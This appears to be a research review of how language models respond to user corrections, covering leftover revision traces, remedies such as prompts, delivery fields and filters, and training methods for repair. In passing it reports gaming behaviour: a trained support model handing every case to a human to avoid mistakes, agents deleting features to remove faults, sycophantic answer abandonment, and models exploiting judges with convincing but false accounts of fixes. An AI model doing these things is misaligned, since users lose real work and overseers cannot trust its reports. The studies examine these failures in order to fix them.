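After a user withdrew an item, 56.9% of replies in the conversation track and 50.3% in the agent track contained a trace of it. Model averages in the conversation track ranged from about 30% for GPT-5.6 to 76% for GLM-5.2. Only 3.1% of replies still included the withdrawn item in their content, so the models nearly always made the change but often mentioned it.

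Many traces were vague, such as "I removed that one." To measure how much the traces revealed, Zhang and colleagues had a model try to name the missing item from the reply alone. It succeeded for 13.7% of replies in the conversation track and 13.4% in the agent track. They then took 1,239 replies from which they could cut the trace without losing anything the recipient needed. The model could name the item from 303 of the original replies, from 24 after they cut the trace, and from 293 when they cut an unrelated sentence instead, so the trace was nearly always what revealed the item.

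When the model itself had added the item, traces of its removal were about as common (56%) as when the user had changed their mind, but the item was recoverable from only 6% of replies. The two cases involve different mixes of tasks, because this test was possible only where the model's first draft happened to contain the item.

### Whether a withdrawal works like a new constraint

Withdrawing an item leaves the model with the same final requirement as excluding it from the start. If a model treats corrections as constraints, it should respond to both in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in the conversation track, using the four DeepSeek and GLM models. The table shows the share of 794 matched replies that contain a trace.

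| Condition | What the user does | Replies with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion at the start | Makes the request and names the item to leave out, in one message | 35.6% |
| Exclusion at the start, longer conversation | Sends the same message, then two more that add nothing | 33.2% |
| Late exclusion | Makes the request, sends a filler message, then names the item to leave out | 48.7% |
| Withdrawal | Makes the request, asks to include the item, then withdraws it | 64.6% |

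The first two rows differ only in conversation length, which had no clear effect. The third row has as many messages as the second, but the exclusion comes last, which added 15.5 percentage points. A model seems more likely to mention an instruction it has just received. In the last row, the item had also been part of the plan before the user dropped it, which added another 15.9 points (95% interval 11.3 to 20.6).

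The constraint reading explains some of this pattern. A third of the replies mentioned an exclusion that had been in the request from the beginning, so there was nothing to correct. Some of those replies would have contained a similar remark anyway. Across all six models and both tracks, the check flagged 24.5% of replies when the user hadn't excluded anything, compared with 37% to 38% when the first message named an exclusion. Stating a constraint therefore raised the rate by about 13 percentage points.

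But a model that only added "don't mention the appointment" to its list of conditions would have no reason to behave differently in the last two rows. The wording of the traces also differed. After a late exclusion, 44.5% of trace sentences repeated the user's instruction. After a withdrawal, only 12.3% did, and the rest were more often the model's own account of what it had changed. There the model seems to be describing an edit, which is closer to justification than to misreading the feedback as a constraint.

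The last two rows still differ in how the user refers to the item. The user names it in the late exclusion but says "that one" in the withdrawal, having already mentioned it. A model might then name the item to confirm which one the user meant, which could help explain why the item was recoverable from 14.7% of replies after a withdrawal but only 5.9% after a late exclusion. When the user asked a model to remove its own addition, the request described the item or gave its position in the list, and models named the item much less often. But they mentioned the removal just as often, so confirming which item the user meant probably doesn't explain most traces.

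The effect of a withdrawal also varied with the kind of document. In business briefs, the trace rate rose from 57.2% after a late exclusion to 89.9% after a withdrawal. In messages coordinating plans, it rose only from 43.4% to 49.7%, and in the summaries under disclosure policies it fell slightly.

The effect was much smaller for agents. In the main experiment with all six models, withdrawing an item instead of excluding it at the start raised the trace rate by an average of 28 points in the conversation track but only 3 in the agent track. In agents' data analysis reports, the trace rate was 27 points higher for items excluded in the first message than for items withdrawn later. The evidence that withdrawals cause extra traces is strong for chats and weak for agents, even though developers complain mostly about agents.

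### Whether the model is just reporting to the user

Many of these traces have an innocent explanation. A chat reply normally goes to the user, who may want to know that the model made the change. A note such as "I've left that out" above a clean document is a courtesy, and other people see it only if the user forwards the whole reply.

The positions of the traces support this. More than half of full replies contained a trace, but only 4.6% in the conversation track and 13.8% in the agent track had one in the body of the document. After people checked these body traces, the confirmed rates were 3.6% and 7.6%. In the four-condition comparison, 82% of the trace sentences after a withdrawal came before the document began, where a message to the user would normally go.

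A rule-based scanner found traces in the body of the document in 7% to 8% of replies after a withdrawal, compared with 13% to 14% when the exclusion was in the original request. A withdrawal therefore mostly adds remarks around the document. This suggests that the constraint reading explains traces like SteGriff's better than it explains the larger number of remarks in prefaces.

The body of a document can reveal what the user removed as clearly as the title that mentioned pork. One business brief ended with a note that restated the figure the user had withdrawn. One summary had an "Omitted:" entry that quoted the sentence it was supposed to leave out.

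If models left traces only to report to the user, they should stop when told that someone else will read the reply. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same four models in both tracks. When the user said at the start that they would forward the entire reply, the share of replies with a trace fell from 59.8% to 36.4%. When the user gave a stronger instruction to return only the document, without any note, preface or explanation, the share fell from 59.7% to 27.5%. The withdrawn item was recoverable from 4.7% of those replies, down from 15.3%.

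For messages to coordinate plans, courtesy to the user accounts for nearly all the traces in the conversation track. When the user said they would paste the reply straight into the chat with the recipient, the trace rate fell from 49.7% to 5.2%, so these models can evidently leave traces out when they know who will read the message. But business briefs still had traces in 50.3% of conversation replies, down from 89.9%. Even with the instruction to return only the document, 15.5% of all conversation replies had a trace before the document began. Courtesy can't justify those traces, because the instruction allowed no text there.

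The remaining traces are hard to interpret because the four models had the highest trace rates of the six, and the check flags some replies even when the user excludes nothing. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat that no-exclusion test with the stronger instruction, so it is unclear how much of the 27.5% comes from the withdrawal. Some replies also contained no document. The user's last message was only "Actually, don't mention that one", which a model could take as a remark to acknowledge before writing anything. In the agent track, 81 of 1,199 replies had no body that the software could deliver, and fewer than 4% of these contained the required content. A bare "Understood, I'll leave that out" counts as a trace, but it has a different cause from a mention of the edits in a finished report.

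The wording of the task also encouraged some of the traces. The original prompt for the summaries under disclosure policies included extracts from the policies and explained which topics the writer could release. When Zhang and colleagues removed this framing, the share of replies with traces fell from 66.2% to 26.1%. People who redact official documents often have to mark the omissions, so the models may have been following that convention. Simpler wording had no consistent effect on traces in business briefs or data analysis reports.

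### Removing the traces

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of preventing traces:

- **prompts**: two sets of standing instructions from AgentCIBench, an earlier benchmark of inappropriate disclosure by agents;
- **delivery boundaries**: software that sends the recipient only part of the reply, either a field that the model fills in for that purpose or the body of an ordinary reply;
- **an output filter**: software that deletes any sentence the scanner identifies as a trace and leaves the rest unchanged.

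The next table gives percentages for the conversation track, then the agent track. A request counts as a full success if the recipient gets a document that has all the required content and doesn't reveal the withdrawn item. The researchers tested the separate field only in the conversation track.

| Remedy | Replies with a trace | Item recoverable | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 / 50.3 | 13.7 / 13.4 | 74.5 / 74.5 |
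| "Restrictive" prompt | 50.5 / 45.0 | 4.9 / 10.5 | 78.8 / 71.3 |
| "Recipient-typed" prompt | 32.9 / 40.1 | 2.7 / 10.1 | 79.3 / 77.2 |
| Separate field for the recipient | 2.4 / – | 0.1 / – | 74.1 / – |
| Body of the reply only | 5.5 / 18.0 | 0.6 / 2.9 | 83.2 / 80.1 |
| Output filter | 10.2 / 19.7 | 1.3 / 3.1 | 84.8 / 81.3 |

The separate field nearly eliminated traces, but 17.8% of requests produced no usable reply because the model didn't fill in the field properly. Across all six models, these failures cancelled out the benefit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caused most of them, but three models filled in the field properly at least 98.5% of the time, so the drawback would be small for those three.

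Sending only the body avoids most of this problem because the model can reply as usual. It can't remove a trace from the document, which is why 18% of agent replies still had one. The filter can remove these traces, and it had the highest rate of full success in both tracks. But it relied on the benchmark to supply a list of names for each withdrawn item and notes about what the recipient needed. A real product would have to work these out from the conversation, so its results would probably be worse.

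The prompts helped agents least, and the restrictive prompt lowered the agents' rate of full success. These results partly support SteGriff's doubts about written rules, although the instruction to return only the document cut traces by more than half.

### Where to record a removal

Deleting every trace has a drawback that the benchmark doesn't measure, because someone may later need to know what was removed and why. tianpan.co's *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* (2026) argues that teams seldom record rejected ideas where a coding agent can find them. Project rule files mostly describe what to do, while the reasons for a removal stay in chat threads and reports, so the agent proposes the same thing again in the next session.

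vcs-python's rules deal with this by separating the history of a change from the reasons for the current design. The history goes in the commit message. A comment can stay in the code if it explains a limitation or an outside bug in a way that makes sense to someone who never saw the earlier version. If a pagination feature avoids a certain library because it fails on large tables, for instance, the comment can say so without mentioning that an agent once used the library and a developer objected.

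Zhang and colleagues tried something similar in one version of the separate field, where the model also had a private field for notes about its edits. The recipient's text then contained a trace in 1.9% of cases, compared with 2.4% without the notes field, and the share of requests with no usable reply rose to 22%. Since the private field made little difference to the recipient's text, it is useful mainly if a person or a later agent will read the notes.

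## Whether training on revision dialogues teaches repair or justification

Prompts and filters can keep a remark about a deleted item from reaching the recipient, but they don't change how the model responds to the next complaint, as training can. An obvious source of training material is the *revision dialogue*, which consists of a request, a draft, a correction and a revised draft. It usually contains both a repair and some talk about the repair, and the training method determines which the model learns.

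### What each method learns from one dialogue

In the example of the bar chart whose axis starts at 50, a demonstrator writes a model reply to the user's complaint. The reply contains an apology, an explanation that the axis exaggerated the difference, the chart's code with the lower limit changed to 0, and a caption saying that the axis now starts at zero. If the reply has 300 tokens, the apology, explanation and caption might take up 60 and the unchanged code 239, leaving a single token that changes the limit.

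Supervised fine-tuning minimises a *loss*, which is high when the model finds the demonstrated text improbable:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it based on everything before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. The model can already predict most of the unchanged code by copying the draft, so it has most to learn from the other 61 tokens. Only one of those tokens makes the repair, and training also raises the probability of the apology and the caption.

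Preference optimisation favours the whole of the preferred reply, whichever part the rater liked. To teach the model to leave out the caption, a developer would need pairs in which both charts are correct and only one has the caption.

In reinforcement learning, a program could read the chart's lower limit and give a reward of 1 if it is zero. The apology doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't directly encourage or discourage it. This method rewards the repair most directly, as long as the program also checks that the rest of the chart is intact.

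### Which turns count towards the loss

If every token in the dialogue counts toward the training loss, fine-tuning also makes the model more likely to start an axis at 50, because the faulty draft is part of the text. In a 2024 study of people correcting a robot arm, Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues tested whether this matters. They collected 795 dialogues in which online workers told a simulated robot which block to move and where to put it.

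The researchers fine-tuned two open vision-language models on these dialogues and on single instructions, using three masks. The table shows how the models performed after a correction.

| Tokens that count | Right block, Idefics2 | Right block, LLaVA 1.5 | Placement error in block widths, Idefics2 | Placement error in block widths, LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 44% | 5.8 | 3.7 |
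| User's turns and final answer | 32% | 37% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Final answer only | 47% | 54% | 5.9 | 4.6 |

Counting only the final answer helped both models choose the right block. Leaving out just the robot's wrong answer helped Idefics2 a little and made LLaVA worse, so training on the mistake wasn't the whole problem. No mask improved placement. The researchers suggest that finding an empty spot is harder than finding a block, and that the models needed the extra text to learn how to do it.

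These models are old and small, and people given the same dialogues chose the right block 75% of the time. The experiment still shows that the choice of mask can strongly affect what a model learns from corrections. It can't show anything about justification, because the answers contained only coordinates. In a chat, the "final answer" would include the apology, so a developer who wanted to teach only the repair would have to restrict the loss further, to the chart's tokens.

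### Learning from complaints in chat logs

Real conversations contain many corrections but few good replies to them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to use the corrections anyway. They had GPT-4o-mini find messages in two public chat logs that showed dissatisfaction, including rephrased requests and requests for more detail. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a better answer to the user's earlier request, either from scratch or when given the original answer and the complaint.

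They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on these new answers, with 20,000 conversations per version. Both models learned to give the improved answer at the first attempt, so they weren't trained to reply to complaints. The table shows the results with data from the WildChat log. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

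| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, written from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| After a complaint, written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| After a complaint, written using it | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint helped on the short MT-Bench questions and hurt on the long WildBench ones. With the other log, LMSYS, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench may be easier. Alternatively, WildBench requests may already be clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

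The second explanation fits the design. If a user asks for a plot and later complains that the y-axis has no label, the training example pairs the original request with a plot that has one. Labeling the y-axis is sensible in general, but many complaints reflect what one person wanted on one occasion, and the model learns to address those too before anyone has complained.

The new answers were also not clearly better. On LMSYS, a separate scoring model scored the answers that used the complaint higher than those written from scratch in only 48% of cases, even when its input included the complaint. When its input included only the original request, the share fell to 19%.

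Liu and colleagues also trained models towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. With the LMSYS data, this left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Praise was a poor guide to quality, partly because some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Rewarding a corrected answer

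*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) includes corrective feedback in the training task. The researchers gave a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, between one and five attempts at each of 8,000 problems. After a wrong answer, the software marked it wrong and prompted another attempt. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on any attempt. A wrong answer earned −0.5, or −1 if it was also in the wrong format. A comparison model was trained the same way but with only one attempt per problem.

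On five maths benchmarks, the multi-attempt model solved 45.6% of problems with one attempt and 52.5% with two. The comparison model, trained to solve problems in a single attempt, improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%, so its training had barely taught it to use a second attempt.

In one example, an apology made no difference to the model's reward. The problem asks for the number $c$ such that $x(3x+1) < c$ exactly when $x$ is between $-7/3$ and 2. The model first answered 140/3. When told that this was wrong, it apologised, reworked the problem and answered 14, the value of the expression at both ends of the interval.

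The software gave negative feedback only after wrong answers, because a correct answer ended the conversation. A model could therefore do well in this training by always changing its answer after negative feedback. Chung and colleagues show that the model learned to correct its mistakes, but their task gave it no practice in keeping a correct answer when challenged.

*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) describes μCode, a way to train a model on corrections by imitation without copying the mistakes. The model writes a program and revises it based on which tests fail. A second model, the *verifier*, learns to score programs from examples that passed or failed. At every point in the recorded conversations, μCode then replaces the model's next program with the highest-scoring one for that problem. Training on these edited conversations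 teaches the model to go straight from any failed attempt to the best known solution.

The main comparison is with Multi-STaR, which trains the model to imitate its own conversations that end in a correct program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within three attempts.

| Method | MBPP, 1B model | HumanEval, 1B model | MBPP, 8B model | HumanEval, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
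| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

μCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four comparisons, but it beat the untrained model in only two. HumanEval has just 164 problems, so μCode's lead over Multi-STaR there amounts to about three of them.

*MURPHY* (2025) starts from the observation that a failed program can be useful if its error message leads to the fix. The method generates several programs for each problem, then several revisions of each failed program. It runs them all and passes the rewards back from the revisions to the drafts:

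$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Bigl(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Bigr)$$

In this formula, $r(v)$ is the reward for program $v$, such as the share of tests it passes, and $C(v)$ is the set of its revisions. Suppose one draft passes 40% of the tests and one of its revisions passes all of them. The draft's credit rises from 0.4 to 1. A second draft passes 60%, but none of its revisions passes more, so its credit stays at 0.6. Training then favours the first draft, even though it passes fewer tests than the second.

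When the models had three attempts, *MURPHY* beat the strongest competing method by up to 6.2 percentage points. The competing methods included μCode and a version of the same training that doesn't pass rewards back in this way. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 4B with five attempts scored 4.2 points higher when trained with *MURPHY* than with the best alternative. First-attempt accuracy was usually similar to the competing methods'.

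Under this rule, a program that fails but is easy to fix earns as much credit as one that works immediately, so the model has no extra reason to write a program that works the first time. Averaging the revisions' rewards would favour the program that works immediately, but OLMo 2 7B solved 42% of HumanEval problems with averaging, compared with 52% with the maximum.

### Penalising a return to withdrawn constraints

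The goal stays fixed in all of these maths and coding tasks. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trained models for conversations in which the user adds, amends or revokes constraints. Its software keeps an exact record of the state after each turn, $S_t = (A_t, R_t)$, where $A_t$ contains the active constraints and $R_t$ the withdrawn or replaced ones. If a user asks for three bullet points, adds a limit of 80 words and then drops the bullet requirement, the word limit is in $A_t$ and the bullet requirement is in $R_t$.

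The main measure is *relapse*, the share of withdrawn constraints that the new response $y_t$ still satisfies:

$$\text{relapse}_t = \frac{|\{c \in R_t : y_t \text{ satisfies } c\}|}{|R_t|}$$

It covers only constraints that an ordinary response would rarely satisfy by accident.

Training had two main parts. The model first learned from examples that had passed every check, imitating them to write out the current state before each response. It then went through a short round of preference optimisation on 931 pairs of its own responses. In most pairs, the rejected response obeyed a withdrawn constraint and the chosen one passed every check. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in 300 new conversations, which included six kinds of constraint it had never trained on.

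| Stage | Relapse | Active constraints met | Conversations without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0% | 79.9% | 29.0% |
| After imitation | 24.6% | 85.3% | 32.7% |
| After preference optimisation | 9.4% | 83.4% | 37.0% |

Imitation training nearly doubled the relapse rate. In a separate test with familiar kinds of constraint, the model wrote the state correctly in 92% of turns, including the withdrawn constraints, but its relapse rate was 26%. Preference optimisation cut that rate to 4% without making the written state any more accurate. Neither misreading nor lack of skill explains most of these relapses, because the model had recorded the withdrawals correctly and needed only 59 training steps to learn to respect them. Imitation training had shown it many examples of obeying constraints but had never penalised it for obeying withdrawn ones.

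The choice of pairs mattered. When the rejected responses broke active constraints instead, relapse rose to 28.4%. When the researchers swapped the labels in half of the pairs, relapse hardly changed. Preference optimisation taught the model the particular contrast in the pairs, which suggests that pairs differing only in a revision trace could teach it to leave such traces out. Varshney and Yadav did not test this, and their checks would usually accept a response that announced it had dropped the bullets, as long as it contained no bullets.

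When the untrained model was given a perfect list of only the active constraints, its relapse rate was 14.8%. The rate was 38.0% when the list also named the withdrawn constraints under a heading that said not to follow them. Image generators seem similarly prone to drawing a lamp when the prompt says "no lamp".

The training also lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%. When Varshney and Yadav repeated the training on Llama with a different random seed, the trained model relapsed less than the untrained one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On Qwen2.5 7B, relapse fell from 23.0% to 14.4%. These results all concern changes to the user's request. A complaint about a faulty output doesn't come with a list of active and withdrawn constraints.

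### Hiding the complaint from the model

A model can't learn to apologise for an error if its training examples never mention one. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to train a customer-service model at a food-delivery company. An outside AI model checks real conversations for mistakes, and a separate review must confirm each one. The software then cuts the conversation off just before the first faulty decision, which removes the customer's later complaint.

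GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the smallest change that would fix the decision, and an independent verifier accepts or rejects it. The repair may use only what the assistant could have known at the time. Suppose the order system showed only "not picked up", but the assistant told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair can remove that claim but can't add an order status that arrived later.

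The training method, *self-distillation*, uses two copies of the same model. The *student* sees only the shortened conversation and writes its own reply. The *teacher* also sees the diagnosis, the faulty reply and the repair, and assigns probabilities to each token as it follows the student's reply. Training moves the student towards the teacher by reducing this quantity at each token:

$$\ell_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{v \in K_t} q_t(v)\,\bigl[\log q_t(v) - \log p_t(v)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

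Here $K_t$ is the set of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and $q_t(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. Where the diagnosis doesn't affect the teacher's choice of words, the two distributions are nearly equal and the student learns little. Training therefore concentrates on the part of the reply that needs repair. But because the teacher is given the diagnosis, it might favour words that allude to it, and the student would learn those too.

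Jiang and colleagues trained the same version of the model on the same repairs in three ways, then tested each resulting model on 559 simulated cases.

| Training on the repairs | Cases handled successfully | Cases with a confirmed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None (previous version) | 95.2% | 4.1% |
| Imitate the repair | Training collapsed | – |
| Prefer the repair to the error | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 2.0% |

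The imitation version called tools continuously and never reached the full test. The preference version made the fewest mistakes because it handed customers to a human at the first turn, much like the coding agents that removed a fault by deleting the feature. Anyone who looked only at the mistake rate would have chosen the preference version.

The researchers had only a few hundred repairs, and imitation had worked earlier on a dataset about fifty times as large, so the comparison is better evidence about small sets of corrections than about imitation in general. The self-distillation result may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because Jiang and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between 10 and 16 mistakes on these same cases, and reported the one with the best combined score as the final version.

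Over five rounds of training, the new model's mistake rate fell from 6.4% to 2.0%, compared with 4.6% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. GPT-5.4 still handled more cases successfully (96.8%). Customer satisfaction with the new model started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could have been due to chance. Jiang and colleagues show that a model can learn from its mistakes without practising replies to complaints, but how it behaves when a customer does complain is a separate question.

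### When resistance to pressure also blocks correction

A developer worried about appeasement might train the model to stand by its answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a model's response to justified corrections. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions.

When the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, but when the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one. For example, a model that attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky receives a note saying that Max Bruch wrote it. The abandonment rate therefore measures how often the model gives up a right answer under pressure without evidence, while the rescue rate measures how often it uses evidence to correct a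 wrong one. Because the two messages differ, the rates can't be combined to find the net effect of a single complaint.

The researchers used preference optimisation to train each model to keep correct answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table lists the change in abandonment and then the change in rescue, both in percentage points. Ideally, abandonment would fall and rescue would rise.

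| Questions | Trained to resist pressure | Trained to accept evidence | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Maths | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

On the claim-checking task, the model trained to resist pressure also ignored much of the evidence. On maths problems, the model trained to accept evidence gave in to pressure more often. Training on both worked better for this model, but across all models and question sets, the two abilities still failed to improve together in 7 of 16 cases. Some of the trade-offs Ma and colleagues count are small, with rescue falling by only a point or two. Qwen3 8B abandoned few answers before training, and training it to resist pressure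 raised its abandonment rate on every set.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours. In Lee's experiments, however, the two behaviours separated when models could reason before answering, so the trade-off may depend partly on how the model reaches its answer. Training can also accidentally increase abandonment, as preference optimisation seems to have done in the chemistry model.

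### Complaints that no test captures

Rewarding a model for repair works best when software can recognise the right answer. Jain and colleagues state that their method assumes the correct program depends only on the original problem, not on the conversation so far. That assumption holds for a coding exercise with fixed tests, but not when someone asks for a short summary for a company's board and then complains that it is too technical. The complaint shows what the user meant by a good summary, but a verifier like theirs, which is given only the original request and the latest output, would give the same summary the same score before and after the complaint.

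*MURPHY* leaves noisier feedback to future work because its experiments use only the clean results of running code. Jiang and colleagues considered using customer satisfaction as a reward but rejected it because few customers leave ratings, and those ratings arrive only at the end of the conversation and also reflect late couriers and bad food. An AI judge could score every reply, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When the replies answer complaints, an obvious weakness would be giving credit for a convincing account of the fix.

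Developers could translate some complaints into checks, such as a word limit for "too long." But this turns the complaint back into a constraint, and a model can meet the limit by cutting the one paragraph the board needed.

There is little evidence that skill at repair carries over to other kinds of task. Chung and colleagues trained and tested on maths, and the two coding methods were trained and tested on code. Varshney and Yadav included unfamiliar constraints, and relapse still fell, but the model got worse at following general instructions. If training on one set of formatting rules can weaken performance on another, training a model to repair programs may not make it better at repairing essays.

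### An experiment to separate repair from justification

The main results of these eight studies are based on correct answers, satisfied constraints, mistakes or judges' scores. None of these measures shows whether training made a model better at repairing its output or more inclined to explain it.

A direct comparison would use one starting model and one collection of revision dialogues about charts. Each dialogue would contain a known fault, a complaint, a repaired chart and a reply that apologises and describes the change. The researchers would train several copies of the model:

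- one imitates the whole reply;
- one imitates only the repaired chart;
- one learns from pairs of replies that raters have ranked;
- one learns from pairs with identical repairs, where only the rejected reply contains a revision trace;
- one learns by reinforcement from a program that checks the named fault;
- one learns from a program that also checks that the rest of the chart is intact.

The test would use new charts, and essays, for which no checking program exists. Some complaints would be mistaken. People who hadn't seen the conversation would judge each chart or essay, recording whether the fault was gone, whether anything else had got worse, and whether the text mentioned an earlier version. The researchers would separately count replies that left the fault in place while explaining it or claiming to have fixed it.

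If the copy trained to imitate whole replies left more traces than the copy trained to imitate only charts, but fixed no more faults, the talk around the charts would have taught only justification. If the reinforcement copies improved on charts but not on essays, the benefit of the checkable reward would not have carried over. Responses to the mistaken complaints would show whether any copy had just learned to change its output whenever someone objected.

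Another copy of the model should learn to produce the same repaired charts as first answers, with no faulty draft or complaint in the conversation. If it handled complaints as well as the other copies, their gains would have come from seeing good charts rather than from learning about correction from the revision dialogues.
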